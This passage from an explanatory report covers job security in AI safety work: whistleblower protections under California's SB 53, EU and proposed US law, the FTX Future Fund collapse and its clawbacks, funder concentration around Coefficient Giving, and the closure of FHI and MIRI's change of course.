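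5. He must show that his report contributed to the dismissal. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for a legitimate and independent reason.

Omar has a strong case on the first four steps. The fifth is less certain, because the lab might show that he copied many files unrelated to the danger. If he wins, the court can make the lab pay his legal fees, but a lawsuit may take years and he would need an income in the meantime.

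Now suppose Omar keeps quiet and his colleague Lena sends the same results to an outside research group. The group has tested the lab's earlier models, and she wants its opinion on whether the danger is real. The lab fires her on the same ground.

Lena passes the first two steps but fails the third, because a private research group is not on the list of recipients. She fails it even though the danger is just as serious and the group might understand it better than the attorney general's staff. If her manager had approved the sharing, the dismissal would look unfair but would probably still be lawful under at-will employment.

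Lena would have a better claim if she had also warned her manager, since SB 53 protects that report. But the lab could argue that it fired her for emailing outsiders and would have fired her even without the warning. SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the whistleblower every month and inform directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. That channel would have protected Lena, but it would not have got her the outside opinion she wanted.

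From what is public, the October dismissals look more like Lena's case than Omar's. The three researchers defend their contact with outsiders as part of their jobs, not as reports to a regulator. One of them might still have a claim if they had warned a manager of a catastrophic risk and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal.

### European rules and the federal bills

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive bans retaliation against employees, contractors and suppliers who report breaches of EU law through the proper channels, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An outside evaluator working under contract could therefore have protection that SB 53 does not offer. The directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, though some countries may be slow to apply it.

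Researchers can report to the EU's AI Office through an encrypted tool. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and a dangerous experiment may not be one. Sharing a document with a private research group generally isn't protected in the EU either, unless it counts as a public disclosure. The directive allows public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

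These rules do not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London. UK law makes it automatically unfair to dismiss employees for a protected disclosure, including one about a danger to health or safety, however long they have worked there. To be protected, disclosures to outsiders must meet stricter conditions than reports to the employer or a regulator.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger falls below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, adding protection for contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider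 the amendment the bill's best chance of a vote.

By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still debating the bill in early December, and it is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment will survive. If it does not, Grassley's own bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its supporters will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

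A federal law would help someone like Omar who works outside California, or who finds a serious danger that falls short of a catastrophe. It would probably do little for Lena, because Grassley's bill protects reports to government bodies, Congress and people inside the company, but not reports to a private research group.

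## What happens to nonprofit jobs when a major funder fails or withdraws?

When a donor goes bankrupt, its grantees lose the money it had promised and may have to return earlier grants. Grantees normally keep their existing grants if a solvent donor changes its priorities, but they get no new ones. In both cases, unless another donor steps in, they can pay their staff only until their reserves run out.

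The main examples of a major funder failing or withdrawing are FTX, which went bankrupt in 2022, and Open Philanthropy, which changed its priorities and withdrew from several fields in 2024. Nobody seems to have counted the jobs lost in either case.

### What the FTX Future Fund had promised

The Future Fund, part of FTX's charitable foundation, paid for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to Fortune (2022).

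By June 2022, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 in AI worth $20 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The largest AI grants included $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant based on language models, and $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematician and his students to work on alignment theory. A much smaller grant of $37,500 supported one person's safety research. By September, the fund's total across all subjects had reached $160 million.

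*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a much larger figure from the New York Times, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, so closer to $30 million was at stake for everyone else.

Many of the people who depended on this money had no employer to protect them. Of the fund's first 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, and some of these paid for one person to study or change careers. The fund was only a few months old when people began relying on its promises to make career decisions. It gave more than 100 outsiders their own budgets and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. One of its success stories was a law graduate who received a grant for biosecurity work within 24 hours and chose it over a law firm's offer.

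The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In a letter quoted by Fortune, the staff wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some grantees were left without promised money, while others tried to repay grants before anyone ordered them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

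Grantees still owed money had little hope of getting it in time to pay salaries. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel wrote that month in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that a grantee with a binding agreement could file a claim as an unsecured creditor, one with no right to any particular asset. The process would take months at least, and it was unclear whether anything would be left for such creditors.

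### Why a bankruptcy estate can reclaim a gift

After a company files for bankruptcy, the people running the bankruptcy divide its remaining property, called the estate, among its creditors. If the company donated money while it could not pay its debts, it was in effect giving away its creditors' money. US law therefore allows the estate to demand some of that money back, even from a charity that knew nothing about the company's troubles.

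Open Philanthropy's counsel described two kinds of clawback. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. A fraudulent conveyance claim can go back two years. Lawyers disagreed about whether preference claims would work against grantees, but this made little difference to how much money was at risk, because the Future Fund had existed for less than nine months and every grant it had paid was within the two-year period.

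"Fraudulent" refers to the donor's side of the transaction. Under the federal statute (govinfo, *Title 11—Bankruptcy*), the estate can win by proving that the company made the payment to cheat its creditors. It can also win without proving bad intent if the company was insolvent at the time and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A donor almost always receives less than that for a grant. A charity may do excellent research with $1 million, but the donor can't sell that research to pay its debts.

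Congress created an exception for charitable donations in 1998, but it covers only gifts from a "natural person" (a human being). If a man gives 10% of his income to his church and goes bankrupt a year later, the church can normally keep the money unless he gave it away to cheat his creditors. An AI safety nonprofit that received the same sum from an insolvent company does not have this protection, and having spent all of it on the agreed project is not in itself a defence.

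State law can put older payments at risk too. In California, such claims must usually be brought within four years of the payment. The deadline can be later if the creditor could not reasonably have discovered the payment sooner, but never more than seven years after the payment, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

The estate also has a deadline for suing grantees, which for FTX was November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees should be safe if the estate had not sued them by then and they had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A letter demanding repayment did not count as a lawsuit. A charity that received a grant in March 2022 might therefore have waited 32 months to learn whether it could keep the money. The wait may be longer outside the United States. One grantee in New Zealand commented that he would not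 be certain until a six-year limit there had passed, though he thought a claim was unlikely.

### What the grantees paid back

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the UK and the US, then legally housed several projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In late 2023, its *EV updates* announced that the two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022. A commenter in *Habryka's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the US charity had most likely concluded that it had no viable defence.

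Effective Ventures paid the settlement from unspent FTX funds and from other donations whose donors had agreed to this use, so the settlement did not force its projects to find new money. But it also decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations over the next year or two, partly because the crisis had shown the drawbacks of centralisation. The projects' staff kept their work but got a new legal employer.

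Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, was in a worse position because, by its own account, it had received around $4 million from FTX and spent almost all of it before the collapse, largely on offices and websites. It offered the estate a large share of its reserves, more than remained of the FTX grants. The estate refused without a counter-offer and took the dispute to court.

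The FTX bankruptcy also affected other AI safety groups. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. In October 2023, the FTX estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, about at least $6.5 million it had received from FTX, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). It is unclear whether the center repaid any of the money.

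*FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post on the findings of an examiner in the case, says the estate collected a total of about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. FTX's lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations were not worth the cost of pursuing. Even so, the post cites personal knowledge of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters. These letters cost the estate very little, but they can frighten people who have already spent their grants on rent.

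FTX's customers eventually did better than most people had expected. FTX estimated that it could pay them at least 118% of what their accounts had been worth in November 2022, according to The Paypers' *FTX obtains court approval for its bankruptcy plan*. But the court didn't approve that plan until October 2024, long after Effective Ventures had repaid its grants. Grantees deciding in 2023 whether to settle could not count on the estate having more than enough money.

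Emergency help from other donors reached some of the people affected. Open Philanthropy supported some organisations and separately gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees through a career change. If a typical person needed $50,000, that money would have covered about 15 people, a small share of those the Future Fund had been paying. Grantees who found no other funding had to live on savings or take other work. Most had never been employees, so their losses would not appear in any count of layoffs.

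### How many months the reserves last

When a charity loses one of several funders, its runway depends on its monthly shortfall, which is its spending minus whatever income continues.

Suppose a charity spends $250,000 a month, receives the same amount in donations, and has $1.5 million in reserve. One funder provides 60% of its income, or $150,000 a month. If that funder stops paying and the other donations continue, the reserves can cover the shortfall for ten months. If the funder is bankrupt and the charity has to set aside $500,000 in case of a clawback, the remaining $1 million lasts less than seven months.

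Staff are likely to lose their jobs before that. A responsible director keeps enough money to close properly, including notice pay, unused holiday and the rest of the office lease. If those costs equal two months of normal spending, another $500,000 cannot be spent on running the charity, which leaves just over three months to find a new donor.

| Situation | Reserves free to spend | Monthly shortfall | Time left |
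|---|---|---|---|
| All income stops | $1.5 million | $250,000 | 6 months |
| Largest funder stops | $1.5 million | $150,000 | 10 months |
| Largest funder stops, with a clawback risk | $1 million | $150,000 | 6.7 months |
| The same, keeping money to close properly | $500,000 | $150,000 | 3.3 months |
| Clawback risk, with spending cut by 30% at once | $1 million | $75,000 | 13.3 months |

The last row shows why charities may lay people off while they still have plenty of money. Cutting spending by 30% in the first month doubles the time left, from 6.7 months to 13.3. Since salaries are the main cost at most research nonprofits, a cut that size probably means losing about three in ten staff. Some of them could have stayed if a new donor had turned up in month four. But a director who waits and finds no new donor will eventually have to cut spending by 60% to live on the remaining income.

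FTX's grantees also had to guess how much to set aside for possible repayment. Effective Ventures repaid everything it had received from FTX in 2022, while some small grantees probably repaid nothing. A cautious board would have frozen the full amount for two years, which could mean not hiring or not renewing contracts, even if no claim ever came.

### When a solvent funder changes its priorities

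Open Philanthropy mostly advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and announced that it wanted to help more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It said in a press release that day that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

In June 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several subjects that together made up less than 5% of its grantmaking, and *An update from Good Ventures* includes an apology to the grantees. A commenter listed the subjects they knew of: the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). None of these is AI safety in the narrow sense, but some organisations and researchers work on both these subjects and AI safety.

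The change was small for Good Ventures but large for some of its grantees. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, had relied on this money for much of its recent work. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support its research on insects through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. A specialist on one of those projects could lose their job even though the organisation was healthy and its biggest supporter was giving away more money than ever.

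Good Ventures later reopened some of the areas it had closed, and again considered grants on digital minds and on a wider range of AI policy work on the political right. The change probably came too late for researchers who had spent the intervening months applying for jobs in other fields.

Lightcone was also short of money while still dealing with FTX. In late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure asked readers for about $3 million to cover the next twelve months, citing "a shifting funding landscape" in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. A year later, it needed about $2 million more (habryka, 2025, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*). In 2026, though, Moskovitz agreed to give about $5 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Lightcone had built. An organisation may therefore win back a donor who seemed lost, if it can raise enough money elsewhere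 in the meantime.

A donor's overall budget can change as quickly as the list of subjects it funds. In March 2025, Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders had planned, which was one reason to look for other donors. A year later, he described Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate their giving" in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A nonprofit director who relied on the first statement to plan for 2026 would have been too cautious, and relying on the second to plan for 2028 may be too optimistic.

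### Funds that slow down or close

Some funders withdraw without saying so. Until 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supported individuals and small new projects, made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth around $5 million to $6 million. Its public database lists only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The fund did not announce its closure until August 2026. Researchers who relied on renewing its grants had lost most of their chances long before then.

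The Long-Term Future Fund's closure had little to do with a shortage of money. In *Closing the LTFF*, the managers explained that they had decided to step back, and that donors had trusted them personally to spend the money well. The Transformative AI Fund now funds much of the same kind of work with a new team, but a grantee's good record with the old managers may count for less with the new ones.

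Most of the other known closures in 2025 and 2026 were also of funders or organisations that handle their grants. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). The Meridian Institute, which had run an AI safety fund for a group of AI companies, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The group took over the fund, which now appears to be winding down. There is no reliable count of layoffs at AI safety nonprofits in those two years. Some long-standing groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shrank, but that could be because they changed strategy rather than because they lost a donor.

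A late funding decision can do as much harm as a refusal, because a charity with four months of reserves can run out of money while waiting for a grant that it eventually gets. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, was due to choose the winners of two AI safety programmes in summer 2026 but had announced none by 1 November, according to Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, admitted to delays in its 2026 round and did not process some applications that its evaluators had recommended.

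Even an announced grant is not completely safe. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a researcher's grant three days after publishing the recommendation, because of his public statements. The Navigation Fund once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found little sign of the money.

### How concentrated the money is

Manifund keeps the most detailed public list of AI safety funders. The totals in the table are sums of its estimates, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another.

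| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion, for all catastrophic risks | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Mainly its own assets |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
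| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million | Various |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion | |

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the 2025 total. Its 2026 share is harder to work out because the $1 billion also covers dangers such as engineered pandemics. The share would be 54% if all of that money went to AI, and 34% if only the roughly $447 million in relevant grants it had made public by the autumn did. Either share is lower than the year before but still much larger than any other funder's.

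These figures understate how much depends on one couple. Moskovitz is providing $29 million, nearly half, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers and has also become a funder, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. A job applicant might be reassured to see three funders on a nonprofit's website without knowing that all three get much of their money from the same fortune.

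Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million in 2025, or about a fifth of its total across all causes. But it still advises on those gifts, so if its staff lose confidence in a grantee, several donors may withdraw at the same time.

For now, growth in funding makes these risks less serious. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In September 2026, it began inviting people to start new safety organisations, with funding that could reach $200 million or more for the largest. A laid-off researcher has more places to apply to than in 2022. But the quick growth also means that many nonprofits have never been through a year in which their main donor gave less, so their recent record of keeping staff is a poor guide to how they would cope with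 one.

### New money from AI companies

Much of the expected growth depends on people who have become rich from AI. EA Funds described its Transformative AI Fund at launch as a bet that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive". There seems to be no public total for donations by frontier lab employees. Some of the largest gifts may not have happened yet, because Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026 and companies usually bar staff from selling for some months after a listing.

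The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a donor whose wealth depends on a lab. It owns a large stake in OpenAI and could become the second-largest funder in the field. As of 1 November, it had not published a list of its AI safety grants and had no way for safety researchers to apply, so grantees had little they could plan around.

Several older funders also have links to the labs. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Macroscopic, under an earlier name, also invested. Little is public about how much of those stakes they still hold. A fall in Anthropic's value could lead all four to give less in the same year, though it would not necessarily end their giving, because they were already wealthy before they invested.

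New donors therefore protect nonprofits against some dangers better than others. Suppose a charity gets half its income from each of two donors, and each has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If both would stop only because of the same fall in AI shares, that chance is 10%, and the second donor doesn't protect the charity against such a fall. The second donor would still protect it against a personal disagreement with the first, or a decision like the one Good Ventures made in 2024.

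A few funders are more independent. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and that no single donor dominates it. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has €50 million from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, to spend over three to seven years. Together they expect to give about $110 million in 2026, or 6% of the total. Even that money may depend partly on AI, since a technology investor's fortune is likely to shrink when technology shares fall.

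## Why have long-standing AI risk institutes closed or changed course?

Long-standing AI risk institutes have usually closed or changed course for reasons other than money. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024, although FHI had never managed to spend much of its largest grant. That June, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, parted with a team whose subject it had pursued since 2013, although it still had about two years of reserves.

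FHI closed after it lost the support of the university faculty that housed it, and MIRI changed course because its leaders stopped believing that their own research would succeed in time. Researchers can lose their jobs for either reason even when their employer has large financial reserves.

### The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with enough money for three years. Its researchers studied dangers that could end humanity or ruin its prospects, and from about 2011 they focused increasingly on AI. FHI peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history (Sandberg, 2024).

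FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had to process its hiring and grants. Eventually, most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers. It also grew larger than the faculty, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a journalist's account based on interviews with former staff.

A former assistant director told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and work with companies, but the faculty's procedures were slow. FHI's staff joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was the work it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

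FHI was also difficult for Oxford to work with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former manager there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email system. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the bill. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages.

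Starting in 2020, the faculty barred the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from raising money or hiring, according to the closing statement on the institute's website. The faculty sometimes relaxed the hiring ban after negotiation, but FHI never recovered.

A hiring freeze was especially damaging to FHI because it normally hired people for only two or three years. Sandberg estimates that about 30% received an offer to stay longer. He defends the short contracts because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and they let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates. But they also meant that most researchers could expect to lose their jobs even when the institute was thriving.

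Suppose an institute has 30 researchers on three-year contracts, and ten contracts end each year. If it renews three of them, seven people leave each year, and it normally hires seven replacements. Under a complete hiring freeze it replaces nobody, so after three years only nine of the original 30 remain, even though the faculty has dismissed no one.

FHI shrank in a similar way. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned that August. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised him for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. By June 2022, staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level.

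In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but the university reportedly refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. In August, the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

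A few months later the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, so staff had perhaps four to six months' warning that their jobs would end. But Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, told Ough that he learned of the closure itself in March 2024, from an IT worker who had come to collect his computer.

### What Oxford said

Oxford has publicly given little explanation. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. In another statement, quoted in the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the closure a "difficult decision". Both times, it acknowledged FHI's contribution and said other Oxford researchers were likely to continue the work.

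Bostrom reported a more specific reason, that Oxford lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and the university has not contradicted him. He also said that when he asked whether the 1996 email had played a part, the university told him it had not. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the conflict, though it may have made FHI harder to save.

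The former staff who spoke to Ough all believed that the faculty had imposed the freezes to stifle their work. Oxford's reason is more plausible than they allow, because someone in the administration had to write or answer many of those 308 emails, and a small philosophy faculty may well have struggled to run an institute larger than itself. But a shortage of administrators does not obviously explain a ban on fundraising, since new donations could have paid for more of them. The faculty's chairman declined an interview, so almost everything known about its motives comes from the people on the losing side of the dispute.

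The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied humanity's long-term future and belonged to the same faculty, was still open when Ough published his article in November 2024. This suggests that FHI's subject alone was not the problem. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand.

### Why donors could not rescue FHI

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI a grant of £13.3 million, based on what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg writes that much of it went unspent because the faculty at first lacked the capacity to process new hires and then stopped FHI from hiring.

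Even when a donor would pay a researcher's salary, only the university could create the post. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered philanthropic money to expand it worldwide. He wanted to hire outside software engineers, but the university found it too difficult to accept the grant, so the expansion never happened. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

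The senior staff discussed several possible solutions: moving FHI to an Oxford college or the physics faculty, appointing a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom, and leaving the university. They suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the transfer to physics. Leaving would have freed FHI from Oxford's procedures, but staff were reluctant to lose their connection with the university.

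Leaving Oxford worked for FHI's AI governance team. According to Sandberg, the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its staff gave up the Oxford name but gained an employer that could hire. The rest of FHI might have done the same in 2021, when it still had many of its researchers. By the end of 2022 it had lost most of its managers and junior staff, and the collapse of FTX had damaged the reputation of donors and groups close to it.

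Most of the well-known researchers found other places to work. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, another part of Oxford, to work on AI governance, and Anders Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a start-up that aims to build safe AI. There is no similar record of where the administrators and less prominent researchers went, and their reputations would have helped them less in finding work.

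### Why MIRI gave up on its main research

MIRI has changed course more often than any other organisation in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. He later decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals compatible with human interests.

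MIRI's strategy update of early 2024 lists the later changes. From about 2006 it tried to build a community of people concerned about AI risk, and in 2013 it began to focus on mathematical theory. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to research that needed more engineering, and in 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. Including the earlier change, that makes five in 23 years, so an employee who stayed for five years would on average have seen about one.

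MIRI's latest change of course began in December 2020, when Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in that research to continue it as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest, to $5.4 million in 2022.

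In 2023 MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic about research and more optimistic about governments. The AI models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of them had expected, which suggested that researchers had less time. Politicians and the public also took warnings of human extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide ban on large training runs was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week.

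MIRI therefore set out to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its update, MIRI said that these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive as part of the same change, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

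MIRI did not change course because it was short of money. MIRI (2024) reported in December that it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and that it had not needed a fundraiser since 2019. If anything, the change put its funding at risk, because MIRI did not know whether donors who had funded mathematics would also fund political campaigning.

Some people inside and outside MIRI disagreed with the new plan. A dissenting note in the strategy update argued that MIRI's real advantage was still research, and that it should produce technical evidence to help regulators write safety standards. One commenter doubted whether people hired for their technical knowledge could do policy work. Another thought that MIRI wouldn't influence politicians and would discourage people from doing technical research.

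### The end of the agent foundations team

The staff most affected worked on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and understand itself. One question in the field is when an AI that can rewrite its own program would keep the properties that make it safe. An answer would be useful if AI systems ever design their successors, but finding one may take decades.

Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and backed the team, but as AI improved, they came to doubt that its work would produce important results soon enough. In June 2024 MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or making it a separate group that raised its own money while MIRI handled its administration, but decided against both.

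The team had known for months that its future was in doubt. Abram Demski, one of its members, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process, and later his search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Although he had more warning than staff at FHI, a little over a month after leaving he still had no funding and was asking readers for monthly donations.

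Comments under MIRI's newsletter (2024) show how hard it was to keep the team together. One person had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the researchers, concluding that the team would be better off running itself and raising its own money than staying in an organisation with no hope in its work. A new body, the Agent Foundations Field Network, then applied for grants on behalf of several former members, but it received only small amounts and they still had to apply for money individually.

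Another commenter saw a contradiction in MIRI's position. They argued that a halt to AI development is valuable mainly because it gives researchers more time, so an organisation campaigning for a halt should want some research ready to use that time. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said that it still funded some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations research existed, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it.

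### MIRI's staff and finances since

The audited accounts in MIRI's *Financial Statements* show how much the organisation changed in the first full year after the team left.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research | $3.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Spending on outreach | $1.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Total spending, including administration | $6.5 million | $7.7 million |
| Of which salaries | $4.3 million | $3.9 million |
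| Of which contractors | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Donations and grants received | $0.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $15.2 million | $12.4 million |

MIRI's spending on research fell by 46%. Spending on alignment research probably fell more steeply, because MIRI also counts most of its AI governance work as research. Total spending rose by 18% while salaries fell by 10%, so a growing budget did not mean more secure jobs, though part of the extra money for contractors may have gone on promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

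The accounts also show that MIRI paid for the change mainly with money it had received in 2020 and 2021, before it announced its new purpose. In 2024 it received only about $600,000 in donations and grants, less than a tenth of what it spent. Without its reserves, MIRI's leaders would have had to find donors for the new plan before they could hire anyone to carry it out.

By December 2025, MIRI's reserves had fallen far enough that it ran its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million and spend about $8 million in 2026, which gave it 15 months of runway, short of its 24-month target. It had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and said it did not know whether to hire one or two more or many more, partly because its funding was uncertain.

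MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including a $1.6 million matching grant. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, together almost four times what the fundraiser had raised. Added to MIRI's forecast reserves, this money would last a little over three years at the planned rate of spending.

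MIRI's jobs now look safer than those at most AI safety nonprofits, if the employee wants to do the new work. Some research continues in a different form, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that its Technical Governance Team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. A researcher on that team has good prospects at MIRI, but a mathematician with Demski's interests would probably have to look for a job elsewhere.

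### The causes compared

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, made a smaller change. In 2025 it narrowed its research to two subjects, according to a summary of its annual review (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). These were the personalities that AI models adopt and "safe Pareto improvements", which are ways of changing how AI systems bargain so that no side ends up worse off. The group had just been through major changes of leadership.

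New leaders often bring new priorities, so the two events are probably connected, though this isn't stated in the summary. A shortage of money is a less likely cause, because the group was seeking $400,000 to expand in 2026 while keeping twelve months of reserves.

| Organisation | What happened | Main cause | What became of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Closed in April 2024 | Host institution | Contracts ended; senior researchers found or founded other organisations |
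| Centre for the Governance of AI | Left Oxford in 2021 | Host institution | The team continued as an independent organisation |
| MIRI | Turned to policy from 2023; ended its agent foundations team in 2024 | Changed view of the problem | The team's members became independent researchers |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Narrowed its research in 2025 | Probably leadership | Not reported |

Leadership also contributed to FHI's closure, since a director more interested in university politics might have kept the faculty's goodwill. Leadership played a clearer role at the Long-Term Future Fund, a funder rather than an institute, which closed in 2026 because its managers wanted to step back.

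Four cases are too few to show which cause is most common, and organisations that fail for lack of money may be small ones that nobody writes about. But these cases do show that a job applicant who checks only an institute's finances can miss the main danger. In 2019 FHI had a large grant, a famous director and more staff than desks. An applicant would have learned more about the danger from its administrators, who knew how long it took to get a new contract approved.

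### Can closing an institute be the right decision?

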